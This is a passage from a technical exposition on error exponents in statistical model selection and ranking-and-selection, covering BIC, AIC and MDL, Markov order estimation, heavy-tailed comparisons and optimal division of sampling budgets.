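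The minimum description length principle (MDL) picks the family that gives the shortest encoding of the data. A code based on a distribution encodes a sample of probability P in −ln P units. De Rooij and Grünwald's *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* (2018) describes the preferred version, which divides the sample's maximised likelihood by the sum of the maximised likelihoods of all possible samples of that size. The logarithm of this sum is the penalty, called the parametric complexity. It is large for a family that can fit many different samples well. For 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown heads probability, the penalty is 2.58, compared with 2.30 for BIC. In well-behaved families, the difference between the two penalties approaches a constant as the sample size grows.

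### A normal sample with a zero or a free mean

Suppose n independent observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1. The smaller family fixes the mean at zero and the larger one leaves it free. If x̄ is the sample mean, freeing the mean improves the fit by nx̄²/2. BIC therefore frees the mean when nx̄² exceeds ln n, and AIC does so when nx̄² exceeds 2. Since √n x̄ is normal with variance 1, the error probabilities are easy to calculate:

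| n | BIC frees a zero mean | AIC frees a zero mean | BIC misses a mean of 0.2 | AIC misses a mean of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.157 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.0086 | 0.157 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.157 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |

AIC's threshold for √n x̄ does not change with n, so the probability that it wrongly treats the mean as a free parameter stays at 0.157. BIC's threshold rises slowly with n, and its probability of making this error falls roughly as 0.8/√(n ln n). Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 observations makes the error only 13 times rarer under BIC.

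Missing a mean of 0.2 requires a large deviation, since x̄ has to fall nearly to zero. The relative entropy between the two normal distributions is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, and this is the error exponent for both criteria. At n = 1,000, however, e^(−0.02n) is only 2 in a billion, while BIC's actual probability of a miss is about 1 in 10,000. BIC misses the mean whenever x̄ is below √(ln n / n), which is 0.083 at that sample size. This boundary approaches zero slowly, so −(1/n) ln of the miss probability is 0.009 after 1,000 observations and only 0.015 after 10,000.

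The exponential decay holds for each fixed non-zero mean, but means closer to zero take more data to detect. If the mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution, BIC wrongly chooses the zero-mean model with probability 0.066 at n = 1,000 and 0.024 at n = 10,000. These probabilities are about eight and ten times the probability that BIC chooses the free-mean model when the mean is zero. Nearly all the misses involve means close to zero, where treating the mean as zero does little harm to predictions.

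AIC overfits more often when there are many larger families to choose from. Suppose each observation is a long list of independent normal measurements, all with true mean zero, and the larger families let the first mean vary, the first two means vary, and so on. AIC chooses a family with at least one free mean with probability about 0.29, however large n is. With 1,000 observations, BIC does so with probability 0.009, which is barely higher than when there is only one larger family.

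### Why overfitting cannot decay exponentially

In *Testing the order of a model*, Chambaz (2006) proved that this asymmetry is unavoidable for independent observations from a nested sequence of families. The order of a distribution is the position of the smallest family that contains it. Underestimating the order means choosing a family that is too small, and overestimating it means choosing one that is too large.

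His proof uses a version of Stein's lemma. In the normal example, suppose a rule frees the mean with a probability that stays above some positive constant when the true mean is a non-zero μ. The lemma implies that its probability of freeing the mean when the true mean is zero cannot decay faster than e^(−nμ²/2), apart from factors that do not affect the exponent. If the rule can detect every non-zero mean, this bound applies however small μ is, so the overestimation exponent must be zero.

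The same argument limits how fast underestimation can decay. If a rule does not almost always overestimate when a smaller family is correct, its underestimation exponent is at most

inf { D(q‖p) : q in a family of lower order }

where p is the true distribution. In the normal example this is 0.02 for a true mean of 0.2, and both AIC and BIC reach it. This limit is positive because the lower-order families stay a fixed distance from p, whereas a larger family has members arbitrarily close to any distribution in a smaller one.

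Chambaz also studied penalised maximum likelihood. Its probability of underestimation decays exponentially if the penalty grows without limit but more slowly than n, the parameter sets are compact, and the log-densities vary continuously and have some finite exponential moment. For exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, choosing the model with the highest penalised likelihood reaches the best exponent under further conditions. He could not determine whether it does so in general, and knew of no proof that any order estimator fails to reach this exponent.

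A heavier penalty makes overestimation rarer. If the penalty is proportional to vₙ, and vₙ grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n, Chambaz shows that the probability of overestimation can fall at least as fast as e^(−cvₙ) for some positive c. But a heavier penalty can also make underestimation more likely. In the normal example with n = 1,000, a penalty of √n reduces the probability of wrongly choosing the model with a free mean to about 2 in a quadrillion, but the rule fails to detect a true mean of 0.2 with probability 0.95.

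Both error probabilities can decay exponentially if the rule ignores small effects. Merhav (1989), in *The Estimation of the Model Order in Exponential Families*, assumes a known largest family and picks the smallest family whose fit per observation is within a fixed amount λ of the largest family's. The overestimation exponent is then at least λ, and for large n no other rule with this guarantee underestimates less often. With λ = 0.005 in the normal example, the rule frees the mean when x̄ is more than 0.1 from zero. The exponents for freeing a zero mean and for missing a mean of 0.2 are then both 0.005, a quarter of 0.02. But as n grows, the rule almost always misses a nonzero mean that is less than 0.1 from zero. Merhav therefore advises keeping λ small.

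These rules correspond to three types of threshold that Polson and colleagues distinguish for a standardised statistic such as √n|x̄|. With a constant threshold, as in AIC, the probability of false rejection stays constant as n grows. With a threshold of order √(ln n), it falls as a power of n, and with one of order √n, it falls exponentially. They show that a threshold of order √(ln n) minimises the average loss if the prior gives enough weight to alternatives near the null hypothesis. For a single normal mean whose prior density is positive at zero, their formula gives a threshold of √(ln n) to leading order, the same as BIC's.

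All of this assumes that some family contains the true distribution. Chambaz proves that if none does, and each larger family comes strictly closer to it, the selected order grows without limit as the sample grows. There is then no correct order, and the choice depends on how much detail the sample can support.

### Markov chains and hidden states

The same asymmetry holds for dependent observations. The order of a Markov chain is the smallest k for which the distribution of the next symbol depends only on the previous k symbols. In *The optimal error exponent for Markov order estimation*, Finesso, Liu and Narayan (1996) study stationary ergodic chains, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time and whose long-run frequencies settle at fixed values. Among all estimators whose probability of overestimation stays below a given value, they look for the one that is least likely to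 underestimate the order. They find the best exponent for underestimation and construct two consistent estimators that reach it. One uses relative entropies, and the other uses a mixture of distributions that an observer can update after each new symbol.

The best exponent is the smallest relative entropy per symbol between a chain of lower order and the true one. For example, if a chain of zeros and ones repeats its last symbol with probability 0.6, the nearest source of order zero produces independent fair coin tosses, and the exponent is 0.0204. This is also the exponent for mistaking the 0.6 coin for a fair one under Stein's lemma, because each step of the chain amounts to tossing that coin to decide whether to repeat.

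The number of parameters of a Markov chain grows exponentially with its order; a binary chain of order 10 has 1,024. Chambaz reports that Csiszár and Shields proved that BIC consistently estimates the order even without a known upper limit on it. They also showed that some MDL estimators fail without such a limit. When the symbols are independent and equally likely, these estimators do not converge to the true order, which is zero.

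In a hidden Markov model, the observer sees only symbols that depend on an unobserved chain of states, and the order is the number of states. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* notes that the gain in likelihood from adding a second state is unbounded even when one state is enough, so the chi-squared approximation does not apply. This left open whether BIC is consistent, and researchers turned to heavier penalties.

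In *Optimal error exponents in hidden Markov models order estimation*, Gassiat and Boucheron (2003) study models with finitely many symbols. They prove that penalised maximum likelihood and a penalised mixture estimator are consistent without a known upper bound on the number of states, and with smaller penalties than in earlier work. Both estimators achieve the best possible error exponent for underestimating the number of states, which follows from a version of Stein's lemma. The exponent for overestimating it is zero for any consistent estimator and most hidden Markov models.

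### When the parameter count misleads

BIC's penalty assumes that the likelihood has a single sharp peak, which is not true of mixtures. Suppose each observation sorts a fixed number of items into four categories, and we want to know whether the observations come from one set of category probabilities or from a mixture of two. One component has three free parameters and a mixture of two has seven, so BIC's penalty is larger by 2 ln n for the mixture. But if there is really only one component, many parameter values of the mixture describe it equally well. For example, if the two components are identical, the mixing weight has no effect.

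Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, calculate the Bayesian score that BIC approximates. Their result applies if all four true probabilities are positive and the prior density is positive and bounded. The logarithm of the average likelihood then falls by 2 ln n for the mixture and 1.5 ln n for one component, so the extra penalty for the mixture should be only ½ ln n. For 1,000 observations, this penalty is about 3.5, while BIC's is 13.8, so BIC requires much stronger evidence for a second component than the Bayesian calculation does.

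Even with a consistent criterion, the parameter counts have to rank the models correctly. Factor analysis explains correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved factors. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that BIC eventually selects the smallest adequate number of factors if every equally good model with more factors also has a higher parameter count. The theorem does not determine which model BIC will choose among those with the same number of factors, parameter count and limiting fit.

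### Poisson against geometric counts

De Rooij and Grünwald tested selection criteria on the Poisson and geometric families. Each family has one parameter, and neither contains the other. Both describe counts such as 0, 1 and 2, but with a mean of 4, the Poisson distribution has variance 4 and the geometric has variance 20. The researchers generated samples of different sizes from each distribution, with means of 4, 8 and 16, and recorded how often each criterion picked the wrong family.

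For comparison, the simulations included a criterion that is given the true mean and therefore chooses between two known distributions. Sanov's theorem predicts that its error probabilities form nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with the same slope for both sources, and the results confirmed this. The Chernoff information determines the slope. It is 0.142 for a mean of 4, so about 16 more observations make errors ten times rarer.

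The other criteria are not given the mean. BIC penalizes both families equally because each has one parameter, so it picks the family that fits better. At a mean of 4, it misclassified geometric samples as Poisson about four times as often as it misclassified Poisson samples as geometric. At a mean of 16, it did so about twenty times as often. The difference in variance helps explain this. Estimating the mean improves a family's fit by about n(x̄ − μ)² divided by twice the family's variance. For geometric samples with a mean of 4, the average improvement is about 2.5 for the Poisson family and only 0.5 for the geometric family.

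The parametric complexity should correct for such a difference, but it is infinite for both families. Setting an upper limit on the mean makes both complexities finite. A limit of 10 gives the Poisson family an extra penalty of 0.53, and a limit of 1,000 gives it 2.03. The extra penalty grows without bound as the limit rises, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of limit. With a limit of 1,000, the criterion favoured the geometric family too strongly.

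The plug-in criterion, which encodes each observation using the distribution that best fits the previous ones, departed most from the straight lines. At a mean of 4, its bias towards the geometric family grew with the sample size, and by 30 observations it mistook Poisson samples for geometric ones about seven times as often as the reverse. When each family generated half the samples, it had the highest error rate of all the criteria. De Rooij and Grünwald traced this to a penalty that grows like ½ ln n multiplied by the ratio of the data's variance to the variance of the best-fitting family member. For geometric samples with a mean of 4, it grows like 2.5 ln n for the Poisson family and 0.5 ln n for the geometric family.

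The most dependable criterion was Bayesian and used the first observation to turn an improper prior into a proper one. Another that performed well encoded a range for the mean before encoding the data. With both, error rates tended to fall slightly more slowly than when the mean was known, which de Rooij and Grünwald could not explain mathematically. Sanov's theorem suggests one reason. A criterion that is not given the mean compares the families at the sample's own mean, and it then classifies more empirical distributions as Poisson than it would with the mean fixed at 4. For geometric samples, this makes the error set larger and the exponent slightly smaller.

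## When the exponent can be trusted

An exponent describes how an error probability falls in the long run, but someone with 100 observations wants the probability itself. The table compares two approximations and four upper bounds with the exact probability that B ties with or beats A in the running example:

| Method | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.291 | 0.0134 | 4.13 × 10⁻¹³ |
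| Normal curve | 0.293 | 0.0127 | 2.30 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Bahadur–Rao formula | 0.485 | 0.0151 | 4.20 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Convex-set bound, e^(−nI) | 0.773 | 0.0763 | 6.68 × 10⁻¹² |
| Bernstein's bound | 0.788 | 0.0925 | 4.57 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Hoeffding's bound | 0.819 | 0.135 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Counting bound | 51 | 393 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁶ |

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give the convex-set, Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds for plurality votes. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, Bernstein's takes the variance into account. The counting bound, from the general proof of Sanov's theorem, multiplies e^(−nI) by the number of types, which is 5,151 for 100 draws. It stays above 1, and so gives no information, until n is about 450.

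The counting bound has the correct exponent, 0.0257, while Hoeffding's has only 0.02. But Hoeffding's bound is smaller until about 2,600 draws, when the actual probability is below 10⁻³⁰. At any sample size that matters here, the factor in front of the exponential affects the bound more than a modest error in the exponent does.

### The Bahadur–Rao correction

Even the convex-set bound is almost six times too high at 100 draws and 16 times too high at 1,000. The weights from importance sampling explain why. A sample in which B leads by d votes has a probability equal to its probability under the tilted distribution times e^(−nI) × 0.775^d. Under the tilted distribution, A and B are equally likely and B's lead has variance nV, where V = 0.795. Each small lead therefore has a probability close to 1/√(2πnV). Adding 0.775^d over all d from zero upwards gives 1/(1 − 0.775), so

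P(n) ≈ e^(−nI) / [ √(2πnV) (1 − e^(−t)) ]

where t = 0.255 is the tilting parameter and e^(−t) = 0.775.

Bahadur and Ranga Rao proved this correction in 1960. *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády, 2012) states it for averages in general. When the scores lie on an evenly spaced grid, as vote differences do, the relative error shrinks like 1/n. For other scores, t replaces 1 − e^(−t), and in general the relative error is only guaranteed to be of order 1/√n. In the running example, the formula is 67% too high at 10 draws, 13% at 100 and 1.7% at 1,000. The error is large at 10 draws because the lead then has a standard deviation of only 2.8 votes under the tilted distribution, so leads of several votes are much less likely than a tie.

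The factor 1/√n also explains why observed rates approach the exponent so slowly. It adds about (ln n)/(2n) to the observed rate, −(1/n) ln P(n). That rate is 0.043 at 100 draws and 0.0285 at 1,000, compared with an exponent of 0.0257. The effect on comparisons between rivals is smaller because C's factor in front of the exponential is about two thirds of B's at every large n, so the exponents still show which rival is more likely to be chosen by mistake.

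An explicit lower bound of this kind needs more draws. *Refinement of the Sphere-Packing Bound* (2012), a paper on communication channels, proves such a bound for sums of independent terms that need not have the same distribution. The bound requires the total variance to be large enough compared with the third moments. With scores of 1, −1 and 0, applying this condition directly requires about 2.8 million draws.

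### When the normal curve does better

At 100 draws the normal approximation is only 5% too low, which is closer than the Bahadur–Rao formula. The table includes the usual half-vote correction for whole-number counts. By 200 draws the Bahadur–Rao formula is closer, at 7% too high, while the normal approximation is 11% too low. At 1,000 draws the normal approximation gives little more than half the true probability.

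The normal curve is accurate when the error requires a deviation of only a few standard errors. Dembo and Zeitouni prove that the exponent depends only on the variance if the deviation of a sample mean goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n. According to their notes, the normal approximation itself remains accurate for deviations of fewer than about n^(1/6) standard errors. A fixed gap eventually exceeds this limit as n grows. In the running example, the gap is 2.3 standard errors after 100 draws and 7.3 after 1,000.

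The normal approximation in Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's theorem on votes has exponent 0.0263, but the true exponent is 0.0257. Contrary to the theorem, its relative error therefore cannot shrink like 1/√n for fixed probabilities. After 10,000 draws, the approximation is too small by a factor of about 390.

An error of this size in a tiny probability has little effect on planning. Dong and Zhu (2016), in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions*, distinguish three ways a selection problem can become hard. If the target error stays fixed and the gap shrinks, the central limit theorem gives the sample size. If the gap stays fixed and the target shrinks, the large deviation exponent does. If both shrink at suitable rates, the exponent can be calculated from the variance alone. For the contest between A and B, the first two approaches give:

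| Target error | Normal curve | ln(1/target) / I | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 179 | about 110 |
| 10⁻¹² | 940 | 1,074 | about 970 |

For a target of one in a trillion, both methods are within about 11% of the right number.

Györfi and colleagues' formula combines the advantages of the two approximations. It uses the normal curve but replaces the number of standard errors with √(2nD), where D is the exact exponent for a threshold shifted by c/n. The constant c corresponds to the half-vote correction and is 0.475 in the running example. The formula gives 0.292 for 10 draws, 0.0134 for 100 and 4.13 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000. The last two match the exact values to three digits, and the first is off by 0.001.

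### Sharper bounds for sets of any shape

The convex-set bound does not apply to every error set, and the counting bound is a poor substitute. But the identity behind the convex-set bound holds for sets of any shape. Balsubramani (2020), in *Sharp finite-sample concentration of independent variables*, also uses it to derive the lower bound e^(−nH), where H = −Σ r(x) ln p(x) and r is the distribution of a single draw given the event. This bound is exact when only one sequence can produce the event, as with heads on every toss. When B ties with or beats A in 100 draws, the lower bound is only about 10⁻⁴⁷, because it does not account for the very large number of sequences that produce the error.

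Another approach bounds the chance that the empirical distribution falls in the region at least I away from the truth in relative entropy. This region contains every error set with exponent I, whatever its shape. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) compares n times the empirical relative entropy with its limiting distribution, a gamma distribution with shape (k−1)/2 and rate one. For three outcomes the limit is an exponential distribution, so the chance of falling in the region is close to e^(−nI) when nI is moderate. The factor of 5,151 is therefore an artefact of the counting proof.

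Recent proofs reduce the problem to a series of two-outcome choices. For the running example, one can first split the draws into C and the rest, then split the rest into A and B. The total relative entropy times n is the sum of the corresponding amounts for these two splits. By the convex-set bound, applied to deviations in either direction, each amount exceeds a value s with probability at most 2e^(−s). This holds for the second split whatever the result of the first. Adding two such quantities gives

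P(n) ≤ 4 (nI − 0.386) e^(−nI), for nI ≥ 1.39

At 100 draws, the bound is 0.67 and the counting bound is 393. At 450 draws, the bound is 0.0004, while the counting bound has only just fallen below 1.

Sharper results exist for how much the empirical relative entropy varies around its mean. In *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy*, Bhatt and Pensia (2021) obtain the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors when every outcome has at least some minimum probability. *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (2022) compares this variation with that of a gamma distribution of shape 2k and rate n/2. Because the rate is n/2, the resulting tail bound decays with at most half the true exponent, which limits its use for large deviations.

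### One extreme observation

When the selection rule compares means, all of these approximations assume light tails. Suppose option A always pays 2, while B always pays at least 1 and pays more than x with probability x⁻³. B's mean payment is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. After 1,000 rounds, the normal approximation puts B's chance of having the higher average at about 10⁻⁷⁴, but the actual chance is about 8 in a million.

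B needs a total of 2,000, about 500 more than expected, and a single payment of a little over 500 is enough. In each of the 1,000 rounds, the chance of a payment above 500 is 500⁻³, or 8 in a billion. When such an error occurs, the other 999 payments usually look typical. With light tails, the shift that causes an error is instead spread over the whole sample.

More generally, if B's payments exceed a large x with probability x^(−c) and A's mean is higher by g, the error probability behaves like

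n · (ng)^(−c) = n^(1−c) g^(−c)

for c greater than 2. In the example, ten times as many rounds make errors only 100 times rarer. Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of heavy tails on simulation-based ordinal optimization*, found this polynomial decay when selecting the best of several simulated systems. Blanchet, Liu and Zwart (2008), in *Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization of Heavy-tailed Systems*, refined their results and noted that the rate depends on less information about the distributions than in the light-tailed case. The formula above uses only the gap and the tail, whereas a light-tailed exponent depends on the whole distribution.

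A single extreme claim can bankrupt an insurer by the same mechanism. Zapata (2025), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema*, derives a polynomial rate for the probability of ruin in this case. Cramér's exponential formula for insurance risk does not cover it because the formula assumes light tails.

A heavy tail can reverse the ranking if it produces very large payments from a wrong option or very large losses from the best one. If only the best option has rare, very large gains, and its payments can't fall below some fixed value, the error probability still decays exponentially, because those gains can only improve the option's ranking.

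With heavy tails, the required sample also grows much faster as the list of options gets longer. With exponential decay, it grows like the logarithm of the number of rivals. In the heavy-tailed case, having a thousand independent copies of B multiplies the number of rounds needed for a given small error by about √1,000, or 32. *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration* (Li, Fan and Hong, 2025) reviews simulations consistent with this. Selection methods designed for normal data often did well with heavy tails and fewer than about 20 options, but could do much worse with around 500. Li and colleagues also prove a result for a weaker goal than making the error very small. If the variances have a common upper limit and the best option leads by a fixed amount, a class of adaptive methods can keep a positive chance of success with a total sample size proportional to the number of options.

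### When the rate is unknown

When two distributions have light tails and different means, the exponent is positive, but an observer may not be able to find its value. Glynn and Juneja proved that, for broad classes of unbounded distributions, no procedure can estimate the exponent as it samples and stop once the error probability is below a chosen level δ.

Suppose a procedure samples from two distributions and may choose which to sample next and when to stop. It must pick the one with the higher mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is below one half, whenever the means differ by more than a known amount ε. If the distributions may be any light-tailed ones with no upper limit on their values, then the expected number of draws from the one with the lower mean is infinite for every such pair.

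The proof changes that distribution so slightly that samples rarely show the difference, but raises its mean enough to change the right answer. For example, let F have mean 2 and let G be an exponential distribution with mean 1. To construct G′, we multiply G's probability below 2,000 by e^(−0.001) and move the removed probability, about 0.1%, above 2,000 in proportion to G's tail. G′ has a mean of about 3 and is still light-tailed. G's density is e^(0.001) times that of G′ below 2,000 and smaller than that of G′ above it, so D(G‖G′) ≤ 0.001.

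The procedure has to choose F with probability at least 0.95 when the second distribution is G, and at most 0.05 when it is G′, so it needs enough draws to distinguish G from G′. Glynn and Juneja use an inequality of Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, which states that the expected number of draws from G, multiplied by D(G‖G′), must be at least the relative entropy between coins with heads probabilities δ and 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this relative entropy is 2.65, so the procedure needs at least 2,650 draws from G on average.

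Moving a millionth of the probability above 2 million instead gives a distribution with about the same mean as G′, but it requires 2.65 million draws. Repeating this with ever smaller amounts of probability shows that no finite expected number of draws is enough, because the procedure must guard against all of these alternatives at once, even if G is the true distribution.

Even if the guarantee only has to hold in the limit as δ goes to zero, the expected number of draws must still grow faster than any constant times ln(1/δ). Comparing quantiles instead of means doesn't necessarily help either. Glynn and Juneja give an example with mixtures of two widely separated normal distributions, where moving a tiny amount of probability from one to the other moves a quantile across the gap between them.

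For a fixed pair of distributions, the error probability still decays exponentially, but an observer has no positive lower limit on the exponent that holds for every pair the procedure might face. Dong and Zhu note that estimating the rate function is generally harder than estimating the means. *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*, by Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, shows that for small gaps the error probability can be approximated with the exponent of normal distributions, which depends only on means and variances. An observer can estimate the means and variances, but the theorem rules out a guarantee based on those estimates alone.

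### Limits that restore the guarantee

Known limits on the distributions are enough to restore it. If every value lies between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of draws from each of d options:

n = (2b²/ε²) ln( (d − 1)/δ )

If the values are non-negative but have no upper limit, it is enough to know that the mean square of each option is at most v. Glynn and Juneja replace every value above u = v/(2ε) with u. This capping lowers any mean by at most ε/2, so the best option keeps at least half its lead. Since the capped values are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality applies again and gives

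n = 2 (v/ε²)² ln( (d − 1)/δ )

Replacing large values with zero would also bound them, but the worst possible loss in the mean would be four times as large. Similar formulas hold when the limit is on the average of another increasing convex function, such as a power greater than one.

In the heavy-tailed example, v = 4 and ε = 0.5, so the cap is 4. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% with capping then takes 2,358 draws, although comparing plain averages reaches that error with a few dozen. For an error of one in a billion, capping needs at most about 10,600 draws, while comparing plain averages needs about 90,000. So capping is worthwhile only when the target error is very small.

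When the limit is on the mean square, adaptive methods that raise the cap during sampling reduce the dependence on the gap from 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε². In *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2020) also assume a known limit on the average of a convex function, and develop a selection method that samples in batches to save computation.

### Dependent observations

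Everything so far has required independent draws. Suppose observations come in groups of five identical copies. A sample of n observations then has the same empirical distribution as n/5 independent draws, so

P(error) ≈ e^(−(n/5)I) = e^(−n(I/5))

The exponent per observation is one fifth of I. In the running example, with 100 observations in 20 such groups, B has about a 0.185 chance of tying with or beating A. Treating the observations as 100 independent draws would give 0.013.

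Partial dependence usually has a smaller effect. If each pair of vote differences in a group of five has correlation ρ, the variance of the group's total is 1 + 4ρ times as large as with independent draws. For small gaps, the exponent per observation is smaller by the same factor, so a correlation of 0.2 requires about 1.8 times as many observations.

A factor shared by the whole sample is much worse. If a source has a 1% chance of being in a state where B is the most likely answer, and stays in that state for all n draws, the error probability never falls below about 1%. More draws reveal the current state more clearly, but they can't show which answer is most common across states.

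Deng, Vidyashankar and Collamore (2025), in *Sharp Large Deviations and Gibbs Conditioning for Threshold Models*, study a credit-risk model in which hidden factors link the outcomes, and the number of factors grows with the portfolio. In this model, the factor multiplying the exponential depends on the tails of the distributions. With normal tails, the usual 1/√n changes only by powers of ln n, while distributions with an upper limit give a factor of n^(−3/2).

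For a Markov chain, where each draw depends on the previous one, Sanov's theorem has an exact replacement. Dembo and Zeitouni count pairs of successive outcomes instead of single outcomes. Let q(i, j) be the fraction of pairs in which i comes just before j, and let π(j|i) be the chain's probability of moving from i to j. If every transition has positive probability, the exponential cost per observation is

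Σ q(i) D( q(·|i) ‖ π(·|i) )

where q(i) is the fraction of pairs that start with i and q(·|i) is the observed distribution of what follows it. The fractions of pairs that start and end with each outcome must agree, because the end of one pair is the start of the next. Otherwise the cost is infinite. The exponent for an ordinary set of frequencies is the smallest cost among all pair distributions with those frequencies. When the draws are independent, this reduces to D(q‖p).

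A shorter calculation works for average scores. It multiplies each transition probability π(j|i) by e^(tf(j)), where f(j) is the score of outcome j, and replaces M(t) with ρ(t), the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The exponent for an average of at least a is then the maximum of ta − ln ρ(t) over t ≥ 0. This calculation requires only that the chain can eventually get from any outcome to any other.

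Suppose a source repeats its last answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes a fresh draw from the running example's probabilities. Each fresh draw then accounts for five observations on average, as in the groups of five. The eigenvalue calculation gives an exponent of 0.0028 per observation, compared with 0.0051 for groups of exactly five and 0.0257 for independent draws. The exponent falls to about a ninth of its value for independent draws, rather than a fifth, because the number of copies varies. An early B that repeats 15 times is likely to do more damage than three Bs that repeat five times each.

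## Dividing a sampling budget among options

A plurality vote takes all its draws from one source, but competing designs or treatments have to be sampled separately, so someone with a budget of n draws must decide how many to give each option. Large deviation theory identifies the best division, but that division depends on the unknown distributions being sampled. Procedures that estimate the best division as they sample can be much less reliable than equal sampling.

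### The exponent for fixed shares

In *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, Glynn and Juneja (2004) derived the error exponent for a sampling budget divided in advance. Option i gets a share w_i of the n draws, and the observer picks the option with the highest sample mean. If I_i(x) is Cramér's rate for option i, the mean of its w_i n draws lies near x with probability roughly e^(−n w_i I_i(x)).

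A rival i catches up with the best option b when their sample means meet at some value x. The two samples are independent, so their exponents add up to w_b I_b(x) + w_i I_i(x). The cheapest x lies between the two true means, because moving beyond either of them raises both terms. The nearest competitor again sets the overall rate, so the error exponent is

min over rivals i of min over x of [ w_b I_b(x) + w_i I_i(x) ]

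For normal options with standard deviations σ_b and σ_i and gap g_i, the inner minimum is

g_i² / [ 2 ( σ_b²/w_b + σ_i²/w_i ) ]

Suppose A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while B has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Equal shares give an error exponent of 1/(2 × (2 + 18)) = 0.025. In the most likely error, the sample means meet at 0.9, so the mean of B, the noisier option, is off by 0.9 and the mean of A by only 0.1. Giving A a quarter of the draws and B three quarters raises the exponent to 1/(2 × (4 + 12)) = 0.03125, the highest possible value. Reaching an error probability of 1% then takes 87 draws instead of 109.

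### The best shares

With two normal options, the best shares are proportional to the standard deviations. With more options, Glynn and Juneja's best shares satisfy two balance conditions. First, all rivals must have the same exponent, since otherwise it would help to move draws from a safer rival to the nearest competitor. Second,

Σ I_b(x_i) / I_i(x_i) = 1

where the sum runs over the rivals and x_i is the cheapest meeting point for rival i. To see why, suppose the best option's share grows by a small ε. Rival i's exponent rises by εI_b(x_i), so its share can shrink by εI_b(x_i)/I_i(x_i) without any loss. If these savings add up to more than ε, the change is worthwhile, and if they add up to less, the opposite change is. At the best shares, they add up to exactly ε.

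For options with normally distributed outcomes, the second condition becomes w_b/σ_b = √( Σ (w_i/σ_i)² ), where the sum is over every option except the best one, b. If there are nine other options with the same mean, and all ten options have the same variance, the best option should get three times as many draws as each of the others.

An older rule, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chen and colleagues published in 2000, is an approximation to these shares. It assumes normal measurements and a best option that gets far more draws than any single rival. The rivals' shares are then proportional to (σ_i/g_i)². Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, use an example with means 1, 0 and −0.5 and a variance of 0.5 for each option:

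| Rule | Share of option 1 | Share of option 2 | Share of option 3 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| OCBA | 0.431 | 0.394 | 0.175 | 0.206 |
| Best shares | 0.447 | 0.429 | 0.124 | 0.219 |

Reaching an error probability of one in a million takes about 70 draws when they are divided equally among the options and about 55 when they are divided in the best proportions, a saving of about a fifth.

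Assuming normality can eliminate the gain over equal shares. In an example equivalent to one of Glynn and Juneja's, one option succeeds in 8% of draws and two others in 1%. The best shares are 49% for the first option and 25.5% for each of the others, with exponent 0.0130. Treating the results as normal with the same means and variances gives shares of 66%, 17% and 17%, with exponent 0.0116, slightly below the 0.0117 of equal shares. Averaging the draws in batches makes the data look more normal but does not help, because it multiplies every rate function by the same factor and so leaves the best shares unchanged.

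### Learning the shares while sampling

Equal shares require no knowledge of the distributions. For options that either succeed or fail, Glynn and Juneja also give a simple guarantee. If the best of d options leads by at least g, equal shares keep the error probability below δ when the total number of draws is at least

n = d ln( (d − 1)/δ ) / ( −ln(1 − g²) )

With three options, a lead of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,582 draws, about half of what Hoeffding's inequality required earlier.

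To do better, a procedure has to learn the best shares during sampling. Simulation researchers call this problem fixed-budget ranking and selection, and machine learning researchers call it fixed-budget best-arm identification, where an "arm" is an option. Adaptive versions of OCBA estimate the best shares from the data so far, give the next draw to an option that is below its estimated share, and repeat. Balancing Optimal Large Deviations (BOLD) uses the balance conditions directly, so it doesn't have to solve for the shares after every draw.

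Glynn and Juneja proved that the estimated shares converge to the best ones if every option keeps getting a positive fraction of the draws. They also warned that estimation errors could considerably harm performance, especially when the wrong option is ahead in the early data.

The same approach works well when the stopping time can depend on the data and the goal is to reach a given error level with as few draws as possible on average. For distributions with one unknown parameter, Garivier and Kaufmann proved in 2016 that tracking the estimated shares is optimal as the error level goes to zero. (The impossibility theorem for a guaranteed error level concerned much broader families.) Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, explain why a fixed budget is different. Data that give badly wrong estimates of the shares are exponentially rare,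 so they hardly affect the average number of draws. With a fixed budget, however, errors are also exponentially rare, and such data can cause most of them.

### No procedure is best on every problem

Qin's *Open Problem* (2022) asked whether a single procedure could achieve the best possible exponent on every problem. The natural benchmark is the ideal exponent, which a planner who knew the distributions would get by dividing the budget in the best fixed shares. For two normal options with known variances, one procedure reaches the ideal exponent on every such problem, because the best shares depend only on the standard deviations.

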